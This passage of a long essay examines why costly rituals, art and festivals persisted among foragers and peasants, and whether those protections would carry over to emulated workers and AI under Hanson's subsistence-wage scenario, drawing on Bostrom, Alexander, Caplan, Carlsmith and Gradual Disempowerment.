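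Other scholars doubt that courtship produced the capacity. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *How the Mind Works* (1997), compared music to cheesecake, which people enjoy because it stimulates tastes that evolved for other reasons. Ellen Dissanayake, whom Miller cites for the view that art is an adaptation, traces it to shared ceremony and to play between mothers and babies. Miller predicts that artistic ability should vary a lot between people, run in families and go along with intelligence. A by-product of general intelligence would show the same three patterns, so these predictions can't distinguish his view from Pinker's. A better test would be whether artists in poor societies had more surviving children than equally healthy and well-fed neighbours who made no art.

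### Ritual as proof of commitment

Ritual might also help a group by showing who can be trusted. When a group shares food or defends itself together, some people can take the benefits and do little. If membership requires fasting, early prayers or painful ordeals, someone who only wants the benefits may decide that it isn't worth it. Those who stay can then rely on each other more. On this theory, a ritual works partly because it is demanding, so an easier one would build less trust.

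*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested this on 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States. Communes make a good test because they depend on shared labour and most fail. They also left records of their failures, unlike the forager bands that vanished with their customs. The study compared the number of sacrifices each commune demanded, such as giving up certain foods, alcohol or private property, with how long the commune lasted.

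More demanding religious communes lasted longer, but stricter rules made no such difference among secular communes. A simple version of the theory has trouble explaining this, since giving up meat should show commitment just as well in a socialist commune as in a Christian one. One explanation is that members of a secular commune can ask whether a rule is worth keeping and vote to drop it, while believers treat the rule as God's and keep it long enough for it to help the commune last.

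The direction of causation isn't certain either. A commune that lasts for 60 years has more time to add rules than one that lasts for two. Long-lived communes also leave better records, so historians can recover more of their rules.

Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, followed 454 American communes from 1995 to 2000 and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after accounting for other differences. Earlier comparisons had shown large gaps. In one that they cite, 63% of religious communes founded between 1776 and 1900 lasted ten years, against 17% of secular ones. In the 1995–2000 data, larger communes did better, as did older ones and those that owned their land. Joining fees and shared incomes, which are also sacrifices, did not clearly matter.

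This weakens the case for ritual less than it seems to. Bader and colleagues recorded whether a commune had a religion, but not how much the religion demanded. Their main source was a directory that leaves out monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the most demanding religious communities in the country. They also controlled for age and size, which removes part of religion's effect if religion helps communes last and grow. Five years is also a short period for studying whether communes survive.

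Evidence from individuals supports the same conclusion as the evidence from nineteenth-century communes. *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action* reviews several field studies. On religious kibbutzim in Israel, members who reported joining public prayer more often gave more to a common pool in an economic game. In two villages in South India, people who worshipped regularly and performed public religious acts were more likely to give help, and their neighbours were more likely to ask them for it. In Mauritius, people who took part more intensely in a Hindu festival that involves body piercing gave more to the temple afterwards.

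The Indian villages are the most relevant case here, because people known for their devotion there were also part of the network of people who help one another. That benefit could outweigh a tenth of the household budget. But generous people may just be more likely to worship, in which case a selfish household that started going to the temple would gain much less.

*Explaining costly religious practices* compares this theory with anthropologist Joseph Henrich's rival theory of credibility-enhancing displays. People can easily claim beliefs they don't hold, so children and converts look for proof that a speaker believes what he says. A man who gives his best goat to a god is more convincing than one who only recommends it. Those who watch him come to believe, and some later give their own goats. The sacrifice spreads because it persuades people, and it could spread even if nobody who makes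 it gets anything back.

The difference between the theories matters for value erosion. If sacrifice earns trust, a household that stops loses that trust, and competition protects the custom. If sacrifice spreads by persuasion, the custom may leave those who keep it worse off, and it lasts because the skippers' children adopt it faster than the skippers multiply. In the valley, only about one in 41 of those children would need to adopt it per generation.

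Asking participants doesn't settle why costly rituals survive. *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* reports that committed members rated the costs as high but saw greater benefits, especially supernatural ones. A person who expects a god to cure a sick child has a strong reason to walk up a hill with hooks in his back, whether or not his neighbours later lend him money.

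Unlike courtship display, ritual that builds trust can strengthen the group. Better cooperation may bring in more food or win more fights, so the singing valley could support more than 64 people. It would support all 100 if singers got a quarter more food from each remaining hour of work. Cave art would have worked this way if, as Michael Jochim suggested, it helped crowded communities live together. Competition between groups would then spread the custom, but members who enjoyed the trust without making the sacrifice would threaten it.

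### Work that had nowhere else to go

Many poor people couldn't always have used the time they spent on culture for useful work, although all the calculations so far assume they could. In a northern winter, a farmer could mend tools and feed animals, but extra work wouldn't make the wheat grow faster.

Suppose the 20% of time that the valley spends on culture falls in a slack season, when an hour's work produces only a tenth as much food as usual. A household that skips culture then eats 2.5% more than its neighbours instead of 25% more. If its advantage in descendants shrinks in proportion, to 0.25% a generation, skipping culture takes about 1,840 generations, or 46,000 years, to spread from 1% to half. The valley's population is about 5% smaller than it would be without culture, instead of 36% smaller.

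With few assumptions, this explains why some North American peoples kept storytelling for winter nights and why the Ju/'hoansi chatted in camp when there was nothing worth gathering. It probably also explains much of the beadwork at Sungir. None of these customs had to help people find mates or allies in order to last.

The slack-time explanation also makes a prediction that the others don't. If customs survived because people had nothing better to do, they should shrink when someone finds a profitable use for the spare time. The Agta who took up rice farming and the Londoners who gave up their Mondays off both fit this prediction.

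But idle seasons can't explain everything, because they free up labour, not food. Villagers in Yaitepec spent a fifth of their festival budget on mezcal, and brewing ale used up grain in any season. Some festivals also fell outside the slack season, such as the badly timed saints' days that Montero and Yang studied. In Udaipur, the money spent on a wedding could have bought food on any day of the year.

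### Was selection simply too weak?

Perhaps costly culture brought no benefit, but selection was too slow to remove it. Small advantages often fail to spread. By a standard result in population genetics, a new habit that starts in one household and brings 2.5% more descendants has only about a 5% chance of surviving. Otherwise, the family line or its habit dies out by chance within a few generations. In a group of fewer than about 40 parents, chance matters more than an advantage of this size.

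Selection against culture also stops when extra food makes little difference to people's number of grandchildren, as on new land or after a plague. If such times made up two-thirds of history, the 186 generations in the example would become about 560, which is longer than farming has existed.

Wu's earlier work on English prices complicates this. He compared birth and death rates in the three centuries before 1800 with how much of various goods a day's wage could buy. Cheaper meat and dairy hardly affected population growth. Nearly all of the effect of wages came from cheaper barley and oats, the food of the poor, although these grains made up only about a tenth of the economy. So a little more income made little difference to how many descendants most English families had, which supports the idea of weak selection. But it made a real difference to the number of descendants among families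 who lived on oats, who were also the least able to afford a church-ale.

Weak selection is least convincing as an explanation for practices that lasted a long time or used a lot of resources. There were enough early farming households that could have tried giving up festivals that the outcome with a 5% chance would eventually have happened. Foragers kept using ornaments for so long that selection would have removed the habit even if its disadvantage was only a few tenths of a percent, unless people kept relearning it from one another.

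The amount of culture also isn't random, as it would be if inertia alone kept it going. Societies that face more droughts and floods share more food and labour. Regular worshippers in South India have more neighbours they can ask for help. The badly timed Mexican festivals are the best evidence for weak selection, but even there only the date was clearly a disadvantage.

Different explanations fit different kinds of culture. Stories and hand stencils required so little that idle time is enough to explain them. Hungry families who spend a tenth of their budget on festivals probably do so partly because a good reputation is useful and partly because they fear their neighbours. Persuasion probably brought back many of the children whose parents had stopped taking part. None of this is firmly established, because hardly any studies have compared the number of surviving children in equally wealthy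 households that celebrated more or less.

### The dream time and cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks the culture of poor people mostly did them more good than harm. In *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that our distant ancestors held many false beliefs, but these rarely made them much worse off and "their behavior was usually adaptive". They lived near subsistence in many small, separate societies that changed slowly, so harmful mistakes had time to die out. Modern people are rich enough to survive their mistakes, and the world changes too fast for old habits to fit it. Hanson expects our descendants to live near subsistence again and to look back on the present as a brief age of delusion.

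He also argues that people evolved to show off more in good times than in bad. Few physical goods last long enough to carry wealth from a good year into a bad one, but allies and reputation do. Suppose a family has 100 kilograms of spare grain. If it stores the grain, only 60 kilograms will be left by the next shortage because the rest will rot. If it feeds its neighbours instead, it expects 70 kilograms' worth of help in return, so it does better by sharing. On this view, leisure, charity and ceremony are sensible ways for a forager to use a surplus, and rich modern people overdo them because their whole lives feel like a good year.

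Feasting in good years to store up goodwill seems to be a real pattern. Farmers gave gifts after the harvest, and rites on Tikopia were shorter during the famine. But obligations and emergencies also make people spend when they can't afford to. Mexican sponsors spent about as much after a bad harvest as after a good one, and people often give more than usual when a shortage begins.

The claim that customs are "usually adaptive" is harder to test because it allows for exceptions. The Mexican festival dates were probably one. Nunuku's law was adaptive for about 500 years and then became ruinous within months, although the law itself hadn't changed. A custom is adaptive only in particular circumstances, and the people who keep it seldom know which ones.

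Fifteen years later, Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that the essay had come close to his current concern, which he calls cultural drift: a culture's values and habits change without selection to correct them when they become harmful. The essay had noted that the modern world has fewer distinct cultures and weaker selection among them. Hanson now thinks he missed how fast cultures change from within, and how hard and painful it might be to restore selection pressure.

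Hanson's fear about cultural drift, that too little competition lets harmful habits pile up, is nearly the reverse of the fear of value erosion. Both fears assume that selection on culture can be strong. If selection was always weak, the customs of foragers and peasants were drifting too, and we can learn little from their survival about whether they were useful. The long survival of the badly timed festivals suggests that at least some customs were drifting.

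Hanson's own examples of groups that might restore strong selection are the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons, who he says grow much faster than the people around them. None of these groups grew faster by dropping ritual. The Hutterites farm in colonies in North America and own their property in common. They hold frequent church services, and their faith governs their dress and work. Traditionally, they also sing without instruments and don't dance.

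## Does the human record carry over to emulated workers?

Robin Hanson expects emulated workers, or ems, to earn barely enough to exist. He brought the history of poor people into the debate about them partly to reassure his readers. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016), Hanson points out that near-subsistence wages applied "to almost all humans before a few hundred years ago". If foragers and peasants on such incomes had songs, friends and lives worth living, ems might too. Caplan replied that parents whose child was going to earn a subsistence wage would feel worse, not better, on hearing that almost every animal that ever lived had shared that fate.

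The history is relevant only if emulated workers would be poor in the way peasants were, and if whatever protected the peasants' culture would also protect theirs.

### How copying lowers wages

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson explained the fall in wages with the example of an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't much mind whether there are more people like her. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees as long as the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. She might agree even if the copy had to start out in debt for its own hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so the wage for contract lawyers falls to the lowest she would accept. Even if most other lawyers refuse to copy themselves, they have to match her wage or find other work.

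Hanson later gave Gizmodo a rule for the wage in each type of job:

$$w = h + \frac{T}{n} + e.$$

Here $h$ is the cost of renting and running the hardware, $T$ is the cost of training an em for the job, $n$ is the number of trained copies, and $e$ is any extra cost of getting two productive ems to compete. Suppose training costs 1,000 times as much as a year's hardware. If a million copies share the training, it adds only 0.1% to the cost of running each copy for a year. The rule assumes, as another Econlib post makes clear, that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they haven't organised to avoid competing with one another.

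This is harsher than the human version, in which disease or late marriage could keep subsistence income well above what people needed to survive. Late marriage worked because no couple could have a thousand children, so the habits of most couples mattered. Among ems, copies of one willing lawyer could fill the whole profession, and ems don't catch diseases like malaria. The best human comparison is therefore with the worst-paid labourers of around 1800, in northern China or central Europe, rather than with well-fed Tahitians.

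In his summary of the book, Hanson writes that almost all em wages would be within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor asked whether he meant 50% above subsistence or 1%, and a commenter, apparently Hanson, guessed that 10% would be typical. An em paid four times its hardware cost could spend three-quarters of its income on other things. An em paid 10% above subsistence could spend about an eleventh, close to the share that poor households in Udaipur spent on ceremonies.

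Hanson doesn't predict that ems will have no culture:

| | Hanson's forecast for ems | Nearest human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Perhaps 12 hours in each day as the em experiences it | Hadza men work about 50 hours a week, including preparing food |
| Ritual and religion | More than today, perhaps with more group singing | Very poor households in Udaipur spend a tenth of their budget on ceremonies |
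| Showing off | Less than today, because ems are poorer and know each other better | Festival sponsors in Yaitepec spent heavily in front of neighbours who knew them well |
| Art, sex and parenting | Weaker inclinations, though the abilities remain | Farmers had less music and art than foragers, by Hanson's account |

He also expects ems to spend their leisure in virtual worlds of great beauty. A feast there would use no grain, so an em festival would take little besides time.

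Another weakness of the comparison is that the human evidence describes whole villages, while most ems would be copies of about a thousand people. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson does expect workaholics, but he thinks the most productive people also tend to be married, religious and sociable. That may be true of today's workers, but even a complete record of how average villagers spent their evenings wouldn't show what the most driven among them would have done.

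### Display without courtship

Bostrom thought that dancing, joking and poetry may have survived among our ancestors because they were costly signals. But he gave three reasons to doubt that signalling would protect these activities among uploads.

One difference is that many of nature's extravagant displays attract mates, while ems reproduce by copying. Hanson expects ems to go on falling in love, but an em who wins a lover by dancing well doesn't get more copies that way. Employers and investors decide how many copies to pay for, so charm would help only in jobs that need it. Art would lose whatever protection courtship gave it. This would matter less for customs that courtship never explained well, such as the ceremonies that Arrernte men performed apart from the women, or the beads in the boys' grave at Sungir.

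Bostrom's next reason is that inspection could replace display. Lenders already rely more on bank statements and ownership certificates than on designer suits and Rolex watches, and future auditors might look directly into a mind. Rituals that build trust by demanding sacrifice, such as a month-long fast, could then lose their purpose, because a scan could confirm a person's loyalty. Hanson similarly expects that ems will be able to read the surface of their teammates' minds, and that employers will be able to test ems in simulations the ems can't tell from reality.

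On the other hand, villagers in Yaitepec must have known a good deal about one another, and they still expected each household to take its turn as sponsor, so knowing people well evidently doesn't make display pointless. But neighbours know only how someone has behaved so far. A mind scan might reveal what that person would do under temptation, which has no precedent in human history. Even if inspection replaced rituals that only reveal something about people, rituals that change them, for example by making singers feel close to one another, would still be useful.

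Finally, a costly display needn't be worth having. Bostrom's example is the potlatch, at which rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the north-west coast of North America, publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth. He wondered whether the signals of future minds would be more like the nightingale's song or the toad's croak. History gives this worry some support. Social pressure kept up the music and processions of Mexican festivals, but it also kept up the mezcal drinking and forced some men to sell land. The survival of expensive customs among the poor is therefore not quite the same as the survival of what people valued most.

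### Would employers edit the minds?

Human employers had to take workers' minds roughly as they found them. Hanson's book allows a limited set of "tweaks" to emulated minds, and in 2016 Alexander argued that a few tweaks would be enough to remove nearly everything he cared about.

He started from existing drugs. A high enough dose of Paxil, an antidepressant, suppresses sexual desire, and he expected employers to use an emulated equivalent almost at once. Stimulants such as Adderall keep people on task but can be addictive and harm their health. An em has no body to harm, and if its mind goes wrong, the employer can load a backup. Worst of all, an employer who controlled the reward centre of a worker's brain could make the worker want only to do the task at hand. Public horror wouldn't prevent this, because employers could copy the 1% of people who didn't object.

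Alexander saw such workers as a step towards an economy with no people in it, an idea he took from the writer Nick Land. In that economy, companies run by algorithms mine metal to build robots for other such companies, indefinitely. He saw almost no interesting difference between that world and one full of ems who thought only about work.

Hanson replied that Alexander had "too little respect for the functionality of human behaviors". He thought it made more sense to repair and repurpose inherited habits than to start from scratch. His example was Alexander himself, who worked full-time as a psychiatrist and still wrote long essays on many subjects. Hanson doubted that drugs to suppress sexual desire and distraction would make Alexander much more productive. He thought an em economy would want many copies of Alexander more or less as he was, but offered no assurances about the long term.

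Hanson's argument is convincing as long as nobody understands brains well enough to separate a useful habit from the pleasure that comes with it. Once someone does, the argument is much weaker, because an employer who needs workers to notice hidden problems doesn't need them to enjoy daydreaming. Finding edits that keep the habit and remove the pleasure could also be profitable. A commenter on Hanson's reply pointed out that an em who did the same work with 10% less computing power could take over an industry, and that its designers could charge 5% of its wages as a licence fee.

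Hanson thinks employers would rarely use pain to motivate ems, because they rarely use it in advanced jobs today. Caplan replied that free workers would quit if their employers hurt them, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and fear motivated them strongly. An em's right to quit might therefore matter as much as its wage.

Most recoveries in the human record depended on minds that nobody could edit. Hunger seems to have suppressed the generosity of the Ik and the Minnesota volunteers' interest in socializing without removing either. If an employer deletes a taste from an emulated worker, better conditions can't restore it unless someone has kept an unedited copy.

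### Generations, rest and idle seasons

Hanson noted in 1994 that a few centuries of human history contain only about a dozen generations, so the world changes too fast for selection to catch up. Selection among emulated workers would not be slowed in this way, because nobody has to raise or train a copy. If the Mexican villages kept their badly timed festivals only because selection was slow, similar customs would not have that protection among emulated workers. Faster selection would not threaten customs that helped those who kept them.

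Because human populations grow slowly, poor people also had long periods of relief. After the Black Death, English labourers could insist on being hired by the day, because it took generations to replace the workers who had died. Settlers on empty land could have large families for centuries before food ran short. Employers of ems could end a labour shortage by copying one willing worker as soon as they had the hardware, so ems would seldom have the bargaining power that medieval labourers used to get free time.

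Physical fatigue also forced people to stop working. The Roman writer Columella, whose calendar ACOUP describes, allowed farm workers 30 days of rest after sowing to recover from the ploughing, and 45 days for holidays and bad weather. Ems would not tire physically, but they would inherit the brain's need for breaks and sleep. According to a passage Alexander quotes from *The Age of Em*, mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest, which works out to about one minute of rest for every ten of work.

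With copying, employers might not even need to let workers rest. An employer could save a copy of a well-rested surgeon every morning. When the surgeon got tired, the employer could delete her and start the copy, who would feel fresh and have no memory of the last shift. Hanson calls copies that last a day or less "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the employer loses whatever they would have learned. Rest would therefore be most likely to survive in jobs where experience matters.

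Alexander describes a similar trick with holidays, in which one em goes on holiday every day. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. All the copies remember a life of constant leisure, but at any moment 99.9% of the ems are working. A peasant, by contrast, had to spend the day at a festival to remember it. This arrangement might satisfy someone who cares only about how ems feel about their lives, but it would include very little dancing, which others value for its own sake.

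Idle seasons would protect even less, because ems have no winter. Running more slowly wouldn't give them cheap leisure either. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, so at $s$ times human speed it costs $ks$ per hour. An hour of experience takes $1/s$ hours, and therefore costs

$$ks \times \frac{1}{s} = k$$

at any speed. Cheap time might return if demand for computing rose and fell during the day and owners let idle hardware go for almost nothing. Otherwise an hour of storytelling would cost an em as much as an hour of work, which it seldom did for people sitting around a fire after dark.

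### Exact copies and lasting agreements

In some ways ems would be better placed than any peasant to keep their values. Bostrom thinks error checks could make copying mistakes extremely rare, so an em who loved music could have a million copies who loved it just as much.

But exact copying preserves whichever mind is copied. A drudge's copies would start with no more wish to dance than the drudge had, whereas the children of people who gave up dancing could take it up again. Bostrom also points out that learning and enhancement would still change minds in unexpected ways. And some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves, so a society of ems would probably include such people from the beginning.

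Exact copying would help most against accidental losses. The Sirionó probably lost skills because the people who had them died. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. A society with those copies could bring back its last flute-maker if someone paid to run her.

Ems might also make promises that are much harder to break than human ones. A village could only shun a family that ignored its customs, but Bostrom suggests that advanced minds could let others inspect and control their motives, and so commit themselves permanently to an alliance. An em could also appoint a trusted copy to undo any change to its mind that it would not have approved of beforehand. Such agreements could serve the same purpose as compulsory holy days, which stopped anyone from getting ahead by working more.

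However, a binding agreement doesn't restrain people who never joined it. The Moriori kept Nunuku's law and lost their land to newcomers who had made no such promise. Bostrom likewise argued from theory that a country that subsidised leisure would fall behind rivals that didn't, so only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could protect leisure for good. A singleton could do this without banning drudgery, by taxing it and subsidising people who kept their pastimes. Hanson agrees that stopping selection would take global control of almost all reproduction, and adds that partial limits favour whoever is best at evading them. He thinks such control is far beyond anyone's current abilities. Bostrom worried that a singleton might be oppressive and permanent.

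No society in the record has lived under a world government. The closest cases are the Chatham Islands and Tokugawa Japan, where the sea kept rivals away for a few centuries. They suggest that people can keep an uncompetitive way of life for a long time if no competitor can reach them, but they aren't evidence that a world government would choose to preserve one.

Secure property would let people who like leisure live on their savings, but this simpler solution may not be enough. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, the computer scientist David Duvenaud compared such people to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The Moriori fared worse. They lost most of their land, and a court confirmed the loss. Even if everyone respected property rights, Bostrom fears that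 each person who wanted leisure to survive would leave others to pay for preserving it.

### Can goodness compete?

In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks *Meditations on Moloch* treats as one. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than they could have been, as in an arms race. All the participants would like to stop, so an agreement they can trust would solve it. Families who try to outspend each other on weddings may be in this position.

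In other cases, good values are a disadvantage that no agreement can remove. What the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption holds that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources, then use those resources for something better. For example, a music lover could work as hard as any rival and hold concerts after winning. Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust", a being that wants only to grow and consume. If wasting resources brings a small advantage, the music lover will hesitate because she wants some left for the concerts. Locusts don't see the waste as a loss, so they won't agree to stop.

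Human families could rarely have used the music lover's strategy. If a family gave up dancing for ten generations to gain more land, the descendants who finally had the land might never have seen a dance. Ems with archives could postpone their pleasures much longer and still remember what they were waiting for. The danger, as Carlsmith notes, is that things people pursue as a means can become ends in themselves.

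Every group in the human record that outcompeted another was made up of people with human tastes, so none of them were true locusts. The farmers who replaced Europe's foragers built tombs and held feasts, and the fast-growing Hutterites sing in church. History can therefore show that one human way of life displaced another, but not how any of them would do against rivals without such tastes. Carlsmith makes a similar point about politics, where he thinks a century of success for liberal societies is too small a sample of the possible strategies. Human history is longer and covers many more societies, but it also leaves out strategies that ignore human tastes.

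Carlsmith also asks which good things might survive because power depends on them. Consciousness might survive if any mind clever enough to model itself is conscious. Cooperation might survive too, though he is less hopeful about kindness to the weak. Evidence from poor societies partly supports his view. Partnerships that insured both sides against drought lasted as long as people needed them, while the Aché said they had killed orphans. But the people of Man Bac looked after a paralysed man for at least ten years, though they may have had land to spare. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would require considerable restraint on competition, despite the risk of tyranny or stagnation.

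Emulations are still hypothetical, and recent writers mostly ask these questions about AI systems. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies the wage argument to AI that can do all human work and multiply quickly while other essential resources stay scarce. In a Malthusian past, wages below subsistence eventually rose because the population shrank, but they may not rise if AI can replace all the lost workers.

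AI also weakens Hanson's reply to Alexander, which depends on workers having inherited human minds. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that every culture so far has needed human hosts. Customs that badly harmed their hosts tended to disappear as the communities that practised them lost out to others, which limited how harmful a culture could become. AI systems could keep a culture going without people, which would remove that limit. Ems are an intermediate case because they would still be hosts with human minds, but a custom that made them miserable could spread as long as they kept working well.

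Duvenaud thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because the states needed them. Fourteenth-century landlords put up with labourers' demands for much the same reason. Employers of ems would need workers too, but they could replace any em who insisted on a holiday with a copy of one who didn't.
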